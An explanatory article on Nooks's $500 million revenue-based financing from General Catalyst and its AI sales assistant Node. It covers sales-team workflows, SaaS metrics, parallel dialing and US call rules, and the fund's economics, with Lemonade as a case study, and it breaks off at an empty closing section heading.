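# Nooks's $500 million financing and the launch of its AI sales assistant, Node

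## What Nooks announced, and how software companies sell

On 4 November 2026 Nooks, a San Francisco company that makes software for sales teams, announced a commitment of up to $500 million from the Customer Value Fund of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm. It also announced two products. The Revenue Agent Platform lets AI agents and human salespeople share data and tools, and Node is an AI assistant that watches a salesperson's open deals and proposes the next step. Dan Lee, the chief executive of Nooks, made the announcement on the company's website. Realtid's Swedish news report *Ingen ägarandel* ("no ownership stake") says General Catalyst gets no shares in Nooks. Lee told Reuters the same day, in a report carried by CNA, that General Catalyst takes part of the returns its money helps to produce, but he declined to give the terms.

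Nooks sells sales software. Most of the customers it names, including Notion, Replit and HubSpot, are software companies themselves, and Nooks uses its own product to find more of them. Knowing how a software company wins a customer, and what that costs, therefore makes both the financing and Node easier to understand.

### One deal, from first contact to renewal

Suppose a company sells scheduling software for $1,000 a month, and a chain of dental clinics might buy it but hasn't heard of it. The job of reaching the clinics falls to a sales development representative (SDR), a salesperson who finds and contacts possible buyers and books first meetings. SDRs look for likely buyers on LinkedIn, in trade publications and on the companies' own websites, according to a careers guide from Vault.

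Sometimes the buyer makes first contact, by filling in a form or asking for a trial. Salespeople call this inbound selling and the cold approach outbound. Some companies give outbound work to a separate business development representative, though others use the two job titles interchangeably, as Slack's *How to Build a Successful Sales Team* (2024) points out.

The work is repetitive and there is a lot of it. GitLab, a Nooks customer that makes tools for programmers, publishes its targets in *Sales Development*, a handbook for its staff. An inbound representative has two working hours to answer a newly qualified enquiry and should hold at least 50 two-way conversations a week. An outbound representative who covers large companies takes on 75 of them a quarter and approaches five to ten people at each, or 375 to 750 people in total.

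Salespeople can't keep track of that many conversations from memory, so sales teams plan them as sequences, each a fixed series of emails, calls and messages to one possible buyer. The operations manager of the dental chain might get an email on day 1, a call on day 3, a LinkedIn message on day 5, a second email on day 8 and a last call on day 12. Five steps for each of 500 people make 2,500 steps a quarter, or about forty every working day. Software can carry out many of these steps by itself, as Terho, Salonen and Yrjänen observed in *Toward a contextualized understanding of inside sales* (2023). It was already doing this long before the current generation of AI.

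Suppose the operations manager answers the second email. The SDR asks a few questions to find out whether the chain has a real need, then books a meeting with an account executive, or AE, who takes over from there. The AE explains the product, makes a proposal, negotiates the price and gets the contract signed. The AE may also have to satisfy a finance director and whoever looks after the clinics' computers, since few companies leave a purchase like this to one person. Salespeople call such a group the buying committee, and a deal can fail because one member stops answering.

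An SDR who only sorts and warms up leads is meant to stop good leads from being missed. Terho and colleagues, who interviewed 13 people at eight firms, cite earlier research on the problem. It found that experienced salespeople divide their time between existing customers, new ones and work that isn't selling, and ignore many of the leads marketing sends them. If marketing passes on too many weak leads, busy salespeople start to dismiss good ones too, but if it filters too strictly, it loses buyers. Thirteen interviews are enough to describe how firms organise the work, but not to establish how profitable the arrangement is.

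Once the clinics sign, a third group, which most companies call customer success, sets up the software and deals with complaints. When the contract runs out, this group tries to renew it and sell the customer something extra. Say the chain has opened new branches by then and renews at $1,350 a month. For a subscription business, this last stage matters as much as the first, as the arithmetic below shows.

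All of these people work from the customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where a company keeps its contacts and deals. GitLab uses Salesforce, the best-known one. Before working on a new enquiry, an SDR at GitLab must search the database for duplicates, check whether the company is already a customer, and see whether a colleague is working on it. If a colleague has been active there in the past 30 days, the SDR must hand the enquiry over. Once the SDR has arranged a time for an AE to speak to the buyer, a new record called an opportunity goes into the CRM, according to a 2024 version of GitLab's *RoEs, FAQs and KPIs*, and the company tracks the enquiry as a deal from then on. The handbook also devotes long passages to merging duplicate records and correcting wrong addresses, which suggests that salespeople spend part of their day on clerical work.

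AI companies propose to take over this mixture of research, follow-up and record-keeping. When Nooks (2024) announced an earlier funding round, it said that online research, writing emails to strangers and dialling kept salespeople from selling. Its tools then were mostly for the SDR's end of the process. Its current homepage, *Revenue infrastructure for reps and agents*, lists stages from inbound enquiries through open deals to selling more to existing customers, and Node's first users are AEs.

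The newer products are also agents, a term that vendors use loosely. While a chatbot answers a message and waits for the next, an AI agent works towards a goal, such as getting a stalled deal moving, by taking a series of actions in other software and choosing each one based on the result of the last. Lee makes a similar distinction when he says that a "revenue agent", the company's term, owns an outcome.

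### The numbers that sales teams and investors use

Pipeline is the total value of the possible deals a sales team is working on. An AE with twenty open deals, each worth $12,000 a year, has a pipeline of $240,000. If one in four of those deals is signed, the pipeline produces $60,000 of sales. Nooks says its customers typically build three times more pipeline with its software. Their sales would also triple only if the same share of deals still closed, and deals that a team would previously have passed over may well be weaker.

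Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is the yearly value of a company's current subscriptions. Companies usually calculate it by multiplying the latest month's subscription revenue by twelve, as the software company Vertex did in a 2021 filing, available as CapEdge's *Definitions of Certain Key Business Metrics*. A hundred customers paying $1,000 a month make an ARR of $1.2 million. The security software company Rapid7 has reported an ARR of $840 million from more than 11,500 customers, an average of about $72,000 each.

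ARR measures a rate at one moment, so a fast-growing company's ARR is well above what its customers paid over the past year. If monthly subscriptions climb evenly from $100,000 in January to $300,000 in December, ARR at the end of the year is $3.6 million, but customers have paid about $2.4 million over the twelve months. Nooks told Reuters that it was on track to nearly triple its ARR by the end of 2026. It did not disclose the current figure, so this could mean growing from $10 million to nearly $30 million, or from $100 million to nearly $300 million.

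Net revenue retention, or NRR, is what last year's customers pay now, as a percentage of what they paid then, counting those who left. If they paid $100 last year and pay $135 now, after departures, NRR is 135%, which is the figure Nooks gives for itself. The formula in Stripe's *Net revenue retention (NRR)* starts from the old revenue, subtracts what the company lost to departures and downgrades, adds the upgrades and divides by the old revenue. New customers don't enter into it. Suppose ten customers paid $10 each last year. One leaves, another cuts its payment by $5, and the rest add $50 between them:

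(100 − 10 − 5 + 50) / 100 = 135%

The nine customers who stayed used to pay $90 and now pay $135, a 50% increase. A company can therefore have a high NRR even if it loses a fair number of customers, as long as those who remain buy a lot more.

Companies also calculate net revenue retention in different ways. Monday.com, which sells project management software, averages the rate over four quarters and publishes a second version that leaves out accounts with fewer than ten users, as Ordway's *how saas companies calculate net revenue retention* describes. The rate also depends on the period it covers. Stripe's worked example comes to 101% for a single month, which would compound to almost 113% over a year. Nooks's 135% is strong under any of the usual definitions, but it is hard to compare closely with other companies' rates because Nooks didn't publish its method.

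The last of these measures is customer acquisition cost (CAC), which is sales and marketing spending, including money spent on prospects who don't buy, divided by the number of new customers. If the scheduling company spends $120,000 in a quarter on salaries, advertising and sales software, and ten customers sign, its CAC is $12,000.

### Why growth uses up cash

The dental clinics cost $12,000 to win and pay $1,000 a month. The seller spends the $12,000 before the first payment arrives and needs twelve payments to recover it. After that, the customer is profitable, perhaps for years. General Catalyst's *The Unbundling of "Growth" Equity*, an essay explaining the firm's fund, calls this upfront spending a cash "trough".

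The trough from one customer is shallow and short. A company that signs customers every month starts a new trough each month, and if it signs more customers each month, each trough is bigger than the last. The table compares two sellers with identical customers. One signs ten customers every month, and the other starts with ten and signs 10% more each month. To keep the sums simple, customers start paying the month after they sign, nobody leaves, and running the software costs nothing.

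| Month | Steady seller: cash gained or lost | Growing seller: spent on new customers | Growing seller: received from customers | Growing seller: cash gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$120,000 | $120,000 | $0 | −$120,000 |
| 12 | −$10,000 | $342,400 | $185,300 | −$157,100 |
| 24 | +$110,000 | $1,074,500 | $795,400 | −$279,100 |

The steady seller's cumulative loss peaks at $780,000 after about a year, and the seller recovers all of it by month 25. The growing seller loses more in month 24 than it did in the first month, even though every one of its customers is a good investment. With a twelve-month payback, spending on new customers exceeds income from old ones for as long as growth stays above one-twelfth, or about 8.3%, a month. Growth of 10% a month is a little over threefold a year, close to the pace that Nooks reports.

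The result also depends on NRR. If each customer's payments rose at a rate of 35% a year, the growing seller's monthly receipts would exceed its spending from month 34. It would need outside money until then, and for some time afterwards while it made up the accumulated shortfall. This is why investors who fund sales spending care so much about whether customers stay and buy more. The example doesn't show how large the shortfall is at Nooks, which has published neither its CAC nor its average price, and it leaves out the engineers and computing bills that a real company also has to pay.

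Most young software companies fill the gap by selling shares. General Catalyst argues that this is expensive, and says that most founders own less than 20% of their companies by the time they go public. Microsoft's founders still held almost 80%. A bank loan lets founders keep their shares, but banks require fixed payments on fixed dates, and sales campaigns bring in money irregularly. The Customer Value Fund pays for the sales campaign and collects, up to a cap, from what the resulting customers pay.

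### Where the information comes from

Nearly every figure about Nooks comes from the company itself. It supplied the customer count, the growth rate and the 135% figure, mostly in its own posts and press releases. Nooks is private and has not published accounts to check them against. The Reuters report is good evidence of what Lee said and refused to say, but it attributes the business figures to Nooks, and Realtid takes its quotations from Reuters, so a figure that appears in all three sources still comes only from Nooks.

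General Catalyst's essay is the fullest explanation of the fund. It explains the mechanism clearly, but it is also a sales document that quotes only satisfied clients and ends by inviting companies to get in touch.

Researchers with no part in the deal have also studied AI in selling. Their research bears on whether software agents can do the work of an SDR or an AE at all, which the company's own numbers don't fully settle, even if they are all correct.

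## 2020 to 2024: Nooks begins with a telephone dialer

Nooks began as a rival to Zoom for university classes. In the spring of 2020, Dan Lee had taken time off from his computer science degree at Stanford. He had been working on machine learning at Scale AI, a company that labels training data for AI models, and the pandemic had cancelled the term he planned to spend at Oxford. His friends complained that live online lectures felt like watching YouTube. The Stanford Daily's *Undergraduates create Nooks web application to rival Zoom* (2020) reports that Lee and a high school friend started work on a video conferencing program in May, and that Rohan Suri, another Stanford student, joined them by the end of June. The newspaper lists Andrew Qu of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute as the third developer. Lee later told the podcast host Alejandro Cremades that Suri's roommate, Nikhil Cheerla, joined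 shortly after Suri. The company now lists Cheerla as its third founder.

Students in a Nooks session could see who was in each room and move freely between rooms. Teaching staff could run a queue for office hours. Most of Stanford's computer science department eventually used it, Lee recalled in Revenue Renegades' *AI-Powered Sellers, Not AI SDRs*, and the university offered to pay about $2 per student per quarter. At that price, ten thousand students would have brought in $20,000 a quarter. The founders could also see that students wanted to return to their classrooms.

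They turned the program into a virtual office for companies whose staff worked from home. Nooks' *Feeling Disconnected from your Remote Team?* (2021) announced its public launch in July 2021, along with a $5 million seed round led by the venture firm Tola Capital. Product, marketing and engineering teams tried the virtual office, but sales teams used it most. Junior salespeople had been making calls alone in their bedrooms and getting feedback once a week from a manager who had listened to the recordings. In Nooks they could call from a shared room, listen to each other and copy what worked. Early in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the company decided to focus on this "virtual salesfloor".

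People on a salesfloor spend much of their time listening to phones ring, so a dialer was an obvious addition. The competition was also weak. Lee told Revenue Renegades that most sales teams had only a number on the screen to click, and that a trial of a week or two could show them a doubled or tripled pipeline. Kleiner Perkins' *Nooks* (2024), which explains why the venture firm invested, adds that salespeople were returning to the phone because buyers had tired of email. The firm says, without giving a source, that people open about 1% of cold emails.

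### How parallel dialing works

A salesperson who dials one number at a time mostly reaches voicemail. A parallel dialer rings several numbers at once and passes on the first person who answers. Nooks' *Parallel Dialing*, a help page for customers, describes the current version:

1. The salesperson presses a button, and the software rings up to five people from a prepared list.
2. On each line the software works out whether a person or a machine has answered. If it detects a voicemail beep, it can leave a message that the salesperson recorded earlier. It then logs the call and dials on.
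3. When a person answers, the salesperson hears a short beep, and the buyer's details appear on the screen with a transcript of the buyer's first words.
4. The software hangs up the other lines and keeps those people on the list for another try.

Nooks provides the transcript because recognising a human voice takes time. All parallel dialers have a slight delay while they do this, and Nooks' *Using Transcripts When Dialing* puts the company's own at under a second. Without the transcript, a salesperson who missed the buyer's "Hello, this is Maria" might begin by asking for Maria. The company is less careful in its marketing, where *What is a Parallel Dialer?* promises "no awkward pauses".

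Suppose each person called has a 5% chance of answering. With five lines, the chance that at least one of them answers is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, or about 23%.

A salesperson needs an average of 20 rounds of ringing to reach somebody with one line, but only four to five rounds with five lines. If a round takes 30 seconds and a conversation three minutes, the salesperson has 4.6 conversations an hour with one line and 11.5 with five, or two and a half times as many. In October 2024 Nooks said that most teams had two to three times as many conversations with its dialer, which is consistent with this estimate.

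At that speed, the salesperson also runs out of people to call. Five lines make roughly 250 dials an hour under these assumptions. An outbound representative at GitLab has at most 750 people to approach in a quarter, and could call all of them in about three hours. Many won't answer the first time and will need more calls, but the harder problem soon becomes whom to call and what to tell them, which helps explain why Nooks later built research tools.

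The extra conversations inconvenience some of the people called. With five lines and a 5% chance of an answer on each, an average of 0.25 people per round would answer if every phone kept ringing. The salesperson can take only one call at a time, which lowers the average to 0.226 conversations, so about 9.5% of the people who would answer never reach the salesperson. Aloware, a rival that chose not to build a parallel dialer, says in *What Is a Parallel Dialer?* that these people get silence and then a dropped call.

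For Nooks, 9.5% is an upper limit. The company says its software cancels the remaining calls once the first one connects, so anyone who hasn't yet picked up sees only a missed call. People hear silence only if they pick up after the first person answers but before the software recognizes a human voice. If recognition takes one second and people answer at random times within 15 seconds of ringing, about 1.3% of those who pick up find nobody there. If they all answer within a five-second span, the share rises to about 3.6%. Nooks has not published the real figure.

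Phone companies also watch for this pattern of calling. In its marketing guide, Nooks concedes that a busy dialer without safeguards can have its numbers labelled "Spam Likely" within days. Its remedy is to spread calls over many numbers, watch how carriers rate them, and use area codes that match the buyer's region. This protects the seller's answer rate, but the buyer may get missed calls from several unfamiliar local numbers.

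### US rules on abandoned calls

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulate sales calls in the United States. Both treat a call as abandoned if a person answers and no salesperson is on the line within two seconds of the end of the greeting. The FTC bans abandoned calls, but a caller is not liable if it abandons no more than 3% of answered calls over 30 days, lets unanswered phones ring for at least 15 seconds or four rings, plays a recorded message when no salesperson is free, and keeps records.

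The FTC's version doesn't apply to most of Nooks's customers. Sales calls to businesses are exempt from nearly all of the rule, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The main exception is for office and cleaning supplies that get used up, such as paper and toner, and it doesn't cover software, which the FTC counts as durable. The FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024) extended the ban on misleading statements to calls between businesses, but not the limit on abandoned calls.

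The FCC's rule is broader. In the eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, as of 20 July 2026, it covered sales calls to "any person", and its provisions on abandonment made no exception for businesses. On that wording, it applies to a software company that calls a dental chain. The FCC (2003) adopted its 3% cap because predictive dialers call people before a salesperson is free and so often leave them waiting.

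Another FCC rule may be harder for a parallel dialer to meet than the 3% cap. Callers may not disconnect an unanswered sales call before 15 seconds or four rings, and the rule allows no percentage of exceptions. If the software starts five calls together and somebody answers after eight seconds, it hangs up on the other four after only eight seconds of ringing. Cancelling those calls quickly reduces abandoned calls, but on the plain wording of the rule it creates a different violation.

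Recorded voicemails raise a separate problem because the FCC generally bars callers from using a prerecorded voice on calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. A telemarketing lawyer writing in the National Law Review says the rule also covers business calls, so a message dropped automatically into a buyer's mobile voicemail would seem to need consent.

The FCC may delete its abandonment rule. Its three commissioners voted unanimously on 28 October 2025 to propose doing so, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*, and the agency took comments until early February 2026. Another law firm, Mintz (2025), reports that one of the FCC's reasons is that the FTC's rule makes its own redundant. That is largely true for calls to consumers, but the FTC exempts most calls between businesses, so deleting the FCC's rule would leave Nooks's customers under neither agency's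 cap.

### The two funding rounds of 2024

In April Nooks (2024) announced that it had raised $22 million in a round led by the investor Lachy Groom, bringing its total to $27 million. In October it raised another $43 million, led by Kleiner Perkins, for a total of $70 million. Both were ordinary venture rounds, in which investors bought shares. Lee told Cremades that each began with an unsolicited offer, after which he sounded out other firms. He had kept in touch with investors between rounds partly because they could introduce him to the young technology companies they had invested in, which he wanted as customers.

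Nooks reported that its revenue had quadrupled in 2023, and said in October that it was still growing fourfold year on year. It gave no revenue figure either time. Fourfold growth is easier from a small base, and the company had been selling to sales teams for only about two years.

Nooks made bolder claims about productivity. Lee said in April that SDRs spent 90% of their time on manual work that AI could do, and that salespeople of the future would be "10x as productive". The figures are consistent, since someone who now sells for a tenth of the day could sell for ten times as long if software did the rest. But they would also need ten times as many buyers willing to talk to make ten times the sales.

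By October, customers typically credited Nooks with more than 70% of their pipeline. But a company that makes nearly all its cold calls through one program will credit that program with whatever the calls produce, including deals its salespeople would have found with an ordinary phone. A fair test would give the dialer to randomly chosen salespeople and compare their results with those of the rest. Kleiner Perkins, which had just bought shares in Nooks, said that 80% of customers doubled their productivity within two weeks, but that figure also lacks such a comparison.

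The gains reported for Modern Health, which sells mental health care to employers, depend on the measure. In the April announcement, one of its sales executives reported five times as much pipeline from live calls. Lee later said in SalesTechStar's *Interview with Dan Lee, CEO of Nooks* that Modern Health had made five times as many dials, from 10–20 a day per salesperson to 100–200, which is closer to ten times. Nooks's marketing guide also lists a fivefold rise in dials, along with a 50% increase in meetings. The figures may cover different periods, but a sales manager deciding whether to buy the dialer would do better to plan on the 50% increase in meetings.

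Nooks used the October round to present itself as more than a dialer company. It now had a coaching assistant that scored calls and let salespeople practise with an AI model playing the customer. After a real call went badly, a salesperson could try again with a simulated version of the same person. A prospecting assistant researched companies, listed people to contact and drafted emails to them. Customers paid per user for dialing and coaching, and by usage for prospecting.

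### Replace the SDR, or assist?

Other companies were selling "AI SDRs", products meant to find and write to buyers without a human SDR. Lee placed Nooks between the sales leaders who distrusted AI and those who expected it to replace salespeople altogether. In a post about the October round, Nooks (2024) wrote that AI SDRs filled inboxes with poor messages and made buyers lose trust in sellers. The company said it deliberately called its own products assistants, not agents, a distinction it later dropped.

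The post also claimed that most teams that tried an AI SDR gave it up after three months. Nooks, which was selling an alternative, didn't cite a source, name the products or say how many teams it meant. Even if the claim is correct, it doesn't explain why the teams quit. They may have found that buyers won't deal with a machine, or only that the products of 2024 wrote bad emails, which better models could fix.

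Lee compares selling to recruiting. He told Revenue Renegades that a good candidate with several offers will want to meet someone from a company before joining it, and that a buyer making a large purchase will want the same. If one seller sends a person and a rival sends only software, he expects the person to win.

This works best for expensive products. If a subscription costs $600 a year, an SDR on $60,000 has to bring in a hundred customers to cover a year's salary, and few of those customers will expect a relationship with the seller. Lee accepts that an AI SDR can give a short-term boost to a company that has no salespeople yet, or whose contracts are too small to pay for them. In its post, Nooks also grants that replacing salespeople might save money, and that early users of mass-personalised email gained a temporary advantage. For sellers of cheap products, these points make up a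 fair part of the case for replacing salespeople.

The two sides also disagreed less about jobs than the slogans suggest. Soon after the October round, Lee told Cremades that one salesperson would be able to do the work that used to take ten, and compared the change to farming, where fewer farmers now grow more food.

Nooks also preferred the phone for the data it produced. In GTMnow's *Inside Nooks’ Launch*, an interview from February 2026, Lee pointed out that even a refusal on a call is informative. The buyer may say there is no budget, name the colleague who makes the decision, or mention plans to look at the matter next quarter. A buyer who turns down an email usually doesn't reply, so neither the seller nor an AI model trained on the result can distinguish a badly written message from one that went to the wrong person or landed in a spam folder.

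If the operations manager of the dental chain says on the phone that the finance director chooses the software, the dialing assistant can detect the referral. The prospecting assistant can then look for the finance director and draft an email that mentions the conversation. Lee said that most customers deliberately call junior staff first to learn about their problems, then take what they hear to the managers.

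The comparison slightly overstates the phone's advantage, since at a 5% answer rate, 19 in 20 calls also go unanswered. A call gets a more informative response when someone does pick up, and a parallel dialer produces more of those responses per hour. Some of them will be untrue, because people also say "we have no budget" to end a call politely.

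## 2019 to 2026: how General Catalyst came to pay for other companies' sales and marketing

When Nooks sold shares in two rounds in 2024, General Catalyst had already spent about five years offering companies a way to pay for growth without selling shares. KV Mohan and Pranav Singhvi set up its Customer Value Fund around the start of 2019 and still run it. Mohan had previously sold one company, which made software for analysing shops' data, to Palantir, and closed another. On his page on General Catalyst's website, *KV Mohan*, he traces an obsession with incentives to seven years of night shifts on a San Francisco suicide hotline. The fund he and Singhvi designed also relies on incentives, because it earns money only if the marketing it pays for works.

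### How the money moves

The fund and the company settle accounts for each month's marketing separately:

1. The company sets its sales and marketing budget, and the fund pays up to 80% of it, as reported in Axios' *General Catalyst offers startups a new alternative* in June 2024.
2. The company spends the money. The customers it wins form a cohort.
3. The fund takes an agreed share of what that cohort pays until it has its money back plus an agreed return, which is the cap.
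4. The company keeps everything the cohort pays after that. If the cohort never pays enough, the fund takes the loss.

General Catalyst justifies this by comparing two ways to spend $10 million. A company that spends it on engineers may get nothing, or a product worth billions. An established company that spends it on sales and marketing can predict, within a range, what it will get back over two or three years. The firm argues that shareholders should pay for the risk of engineering because they share in an unlimited gain. It argues that sales and marketing should have its own form of finance, much as a shop borrows against its inventory or a factory against a machine.

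The argument applies only to companies with product-market fit, meaning that people reliably buy their product. A younger company has no earlier cohorts from which to predict the next one.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A software company budgets $10 million for sales and marketing in March. The fund pays $8 million of this and the company pays $2 million. The customers who sign up pay $600,000 a month between them from April. The fund takes 60% of that, or $360,000 a month, until it has collected $9.6 million. If the customers go on paying the same amount, this takes

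9,600,000 / 360,000 = 26.7, or 27 months.

The fund gains $1.6 million, or 20% of the $8 million it put in. Because the money comes back in monthly instalments, the fund has only part of that sum at risk for most of that time, and the gain works out at about 18% a year. The table shows what happens if the cohort's payments change at each yearly renewal.

| What the cohort pays | Months to reach the cap | Fund collects | Fund's result |
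|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 a month, rising 35% each year | 23 | $9.6 million | about 19% a year |
| $600,000 a month, flat | 27 | $9.6 million | about 18% a year |
| $600,000 a month, falling 20% each year | 32 | $9.6 million | about 16% a year |
| $300,000 a month, falling 40% each year | never | at most $5.4 million | loses at least $2.6 million |

The cohort in the last row pays the fund $2.16 million in its first year, $1.3 million in its second and less every year after that. The fund's total receipts from the cohort never exceed $5.4 million.

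The main benefit for the company is that it recovers its money sooner. Without the fund, it would spend $10 million and need 17 months of payments to recover it. With the fund, it spends $2 million, keeps $240,000 a month and recovers its money in nine months, but gives up $1.6 million in exchange.

It also gets some insurance. The weak cohort pays at most $9 million in total, so a company that had paid for the whole campaign would lose at least $1 million. With the fund's help it spends $2 million and keeps up to $3.6 million, which leaves it as much as $1.6 million ahead while the fund loses $2.6 million. (These sums leave out the cost of running the software.)

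### The same $8 million from shareholders or a bank

Suppose investors buy 2% of the company for $8 million, valuing it at $400 million. If the company is later worth $2 billion without having issued more shares, their stake is worth $40 million. If its value falls to $100 million, their stake is worth $2 million and the company owes them nothing. The fund receives $9.6 million if the customers pay, whatever the company is worth. Founders who expect their company's value to grow by more than a fifth therefore do better with the fund, if they are right about the customers.

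Selling shares also sets a new price for the whole company, as Realtid points out. A founder may want to avoid a new price if the last valuation was too generous.

A bank loan is usually cheaper when things go well. A two-year loan of $8 million at 12% costs about $1 million in interest, with monthly payments of $377,000. The flat cohort covers that easily. The weak cohort brings in $300,000 a month in its first year and $180,000 in its second, so the company must find another $3.3 million elsewhere. General Catalyst likens this mismatch between payments and income to the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, and says it is why companies have kept paying for marketing with shareholders' money even though loans cost less.

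### What Lemonade has disclosed

Most of the fund's clients are private and don't publish their terms. Lemonade, which insures homes, pets and cars, is an exception because its shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange. General Catalyst was an early investor in Lemonade.

Lemonade announced the arrangement in June 2023 under the name "Synthetic Agents". Many insurers rely on independent agents, who find customers at their own expense and then collect a commission for as long as the customer stays. Lemonade finds its customers itself, mostly with advertising. It said customers typically repaid the cost of winning them three times over, but recovering that cost could take a couple of years, so it was passing up profitable advertising for lack of cash. General Catalyst would bear most of the upfront cost, as an agent does, and collect commissions until they reached a cap.

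The terms appear in Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, its 2025 annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. General Catalyst advances up to 80% of Lemonade's "growth spend" at the start of each period. Lemonade then pays General Catalyst a percentage of the premiums it collects until the firm has recovered the advance plus a 16% return. The first agreement offered up to $150 million through 2024. Later ones added $140 million for 2025 and $200 million for 2026.

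A commitment of this kind is a limit on borrowing, and Lemonade has stayed below it. The table combines balances and interest from Lemonade's annual report with yearly cash flows from edgar.tools, a website that tabulates company filings. The 2023 balance is that year's borrowing minus repayment.

| Year | Borrowed | Repaid | Owed at year end | Interest expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $19 million | $4 million | about $15 million | $0.4 million |
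| 2024 | $96 million | $28 million | $83.4 million | $6.2 million |
| 2025 | $133 million | $58 million | $158.1 million | $17.3 million |

Lemonade used $115 million (77%) of the first $150 million and 95% of the $140 million for 2025. At the end of 2025, it expected to repay $70.3 million of its balance within a year and all but $3.4 million within three years, which is close to the pace in the invented example. Its net revenue retention, which it calls annual dollar retention, is about 85%, so its customers resemble the example's shrinking cohort more than the growing one.

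General Catalyst describes its cap as a fixed amount, like the $9.6 million above, so the fund's yearly return falls when a cohort pays slowly. Lemonade instead owes a rate of return, which seems to be annual, since its 2025 interest was about 14% of the average of its opening and closing balances. If the company in the example owed a 16% yearly return instead of a fixed amount, it would pay $9.4 million from the flat cohort and nearly $9.6 million from the one that shrinks by 20% a year. The difference is small here, but it means that Lemonade pays for some of the delay when customers bring in money more slowly than expected.

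Lemonade has used the 16% figure for two different things, and both may be right. In 2023 it said General Catalyst would receive up to 16% of the premiums, and in its annual report it gives 16% as the rate of return. Lemonade's yearly premiums grew from $944 million to $1,237 million in 2025. With 85% retention, older customers would account for about $802 million of the new total and new customers for roughly $435 million, and 16% of the new customers' premiums is about $70 million a year. At that rate, with premiums shrinking 15% a year and a 16% return on top, repaying the $133 million that Lemonade borrowed in 2025 would take between two and a half and three years. This fits the company's own repayment forecast.

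It is less clear who bears the loss. General Catalyst says that it gets paid only "if and when the company gets paid". Consistent with this, Lemonade describes the payments as a percentage of premiums collected when it lists its business risks. But in the notes to its accounts, Lemonade says it will repay each advance on "an agreed schedule". The two descriptions are compatible if the schedule sets percentages, but if it sets dollar amounts, the arrangement is much closer to a loan.

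Lemonade also books the balance as borrowings and the return as interest. That doesn't settle the question, because US accounting rules tend to treat money raised against future revenue as debt when the investor's return is capped. Lemonade's chief executive, Daniel Schreiber, told Axios that the structure avoided the risk and the restrictive covenants (promises to the lender, such as keeping a minimum amount of cash) of "debt-like products". The annual report mentions "standard customary" covenants without listing them, so Lemonade has made some promises, though perhaps mild ones.

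### From monthly budgets to billion-dollar commitments

By June 2024 the fund had financed more than 40 companies, most of which General Catalyst had not invested in before. Singhvi told Axios that the fund was paying out "nine figures" a month (at least $100 million) and managing "in the 10 figures" (at least $1 billion). These figures are consistent, since a fund that pays out $100 million a month and recovers each payout evenly over 27 months has about $1.35 billion outstanding at any time.

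The typical client had yearly revenue of $30 million to $750 million and spent $2 million to $20 million a month on sales and marketing. Clients have included the data company Fivetran, the business travel agency Travelperk, the online clinic Ro and the mobile games maker Superplay. Superplay's chief executive, Gilad Almog, called the money "almost like a secret weapon" in a testimonial for General Catalyst.

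Less than a year later, the number of clients had risen only to nearly 50, but the largest deals had become much bigger. In May 2025 Grammarly, known for its writing assistant, received $1 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Grammarly secures $1 billion from General Catalyst to build AI productivity platform*. General Catalyst would receive a capped percentage of the revenue the money produced, but no new shares. It already owned shares, having invested in Grammarly in 2017, so it also stands to gain if the extra marketing makes Grammarly more valuable.

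Grammarly was profitable and had more than $700 million in annual revenue. Investors had last valued it at $13 billion in 2021, when technology shares were near their peak. Even at that valuation, Grammarly would have had to sell nearly 8% of the company to raise $1 billion, and new investors in 2025 might have asked for a larger stake.

A company with a monthly budget of $20 million, the top of the range Singhvi gave in 2024, could draw at most $16 million a month and would take more than five years to use Grammarly's $1 billion. Grammarly would have to spend much faster than that or treat much of the money as a reserve. It told Reuters that it planned to spend on acquisitions too, which the fund's method doesn't obviously cover. But a company that no longer pays for most of its own marketing can use the cash it saves to buy other businesses.

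In the summer of 2026, the David Beckham-backed food supplement brand IM8 received the same amount, according to Realtid, which credits the data company Dealroom. This second-hand report is weaker evidence than the interviews behind the Grammarly figure. Realtid also lists Finom, a European online bank for businesses, among the fund's clients. The Nooks commitment followed in November.

General Catalyst has stayed vague about the fund's size. Mohan's page still gives it as "in the ten figures", meaning anywhere from $1 billion to just under $10 billion. News reports conflict on where the money comes from. Axios reported in 2024 that the fund had its own pool of capital, as did *General Catalyst’s Hemant Taneja on AI, LPs, and raising around $8 billion* (Garfinkle, 2024), a Fortune newsletter based on an interview with the firm's chief executive. But Reuters reported in 2025 that the fund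 drew on the firm's main fund, including the $8 billion raised the previous autumn.

A listing by Inforcapital (2026), a website that collects data on investment funds, suggests that the money comes from a separate pool. It lists four institutional backers for the fund, including CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and a successor called GC Customer Value Fund II. Such listings can contain mistakes, but investment funds commonly have their own backers and numbered successors. A separate fund would also fit the product, whose capped, fairly quick returns suit a pension fund better than investors seeking very large gains.

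### Is it too expensive?

The best evidence on price comes from Lemonade, which found a cheaper provider. In June 2026 it signed an agreement with the reinsurer Hannover Re, which insures other insurers, to replace General Catalyst's money from January 2027. The terms in *Lemonade enters into $250m business financing agreement with Hannover Re* (Gallin, 2026) suggest a nearly identical structure. Hannover Re can pay up to 80% of each month's sales and marketing costs, with a limit of $20 million per cohort. It collects a set percentage of that cohort's premiums until it has recovered its money plus a return, and Lemonade keeps the rest. The return is the interest rate on three-year US government debt plus 5.8 percentage points.

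Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q2 2026* (2026) puts this at about 9.8% a year, more than six percentage points below what the company had been paying. On the $158.1 million Lemonade owed at the end of 2025, six points is about $9.5 million a year. In the invented example, a 9.8% return would cost the company about $0.8 million from the flat cohort, half of the $1.6 million the fund takes.

When its funding is compared with debt, General Catalyst answers that a bank charges less because it expects repayment whether or not the marketing works. That answer is less useful in a comparison with Hannover Re, which also collects its money from the cohort.

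A better defence of General Catalyst's price is that Lemonade was a safer bet in 2026 than in 2023. It had three more years of data on how its cohorts paid, shrinking losses, and about $1.2 billion in cash and investments. Hannover Re's parent was already one of its main reinsurers and knew the business. General Catalyst took the risk when the method was new to the industry, and could reasonably charge for that. A company with a few years of steady cohorts should still ask other lenders for a price before it renews, because on this evidence the saving can be large.

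### Which customers did the money win?

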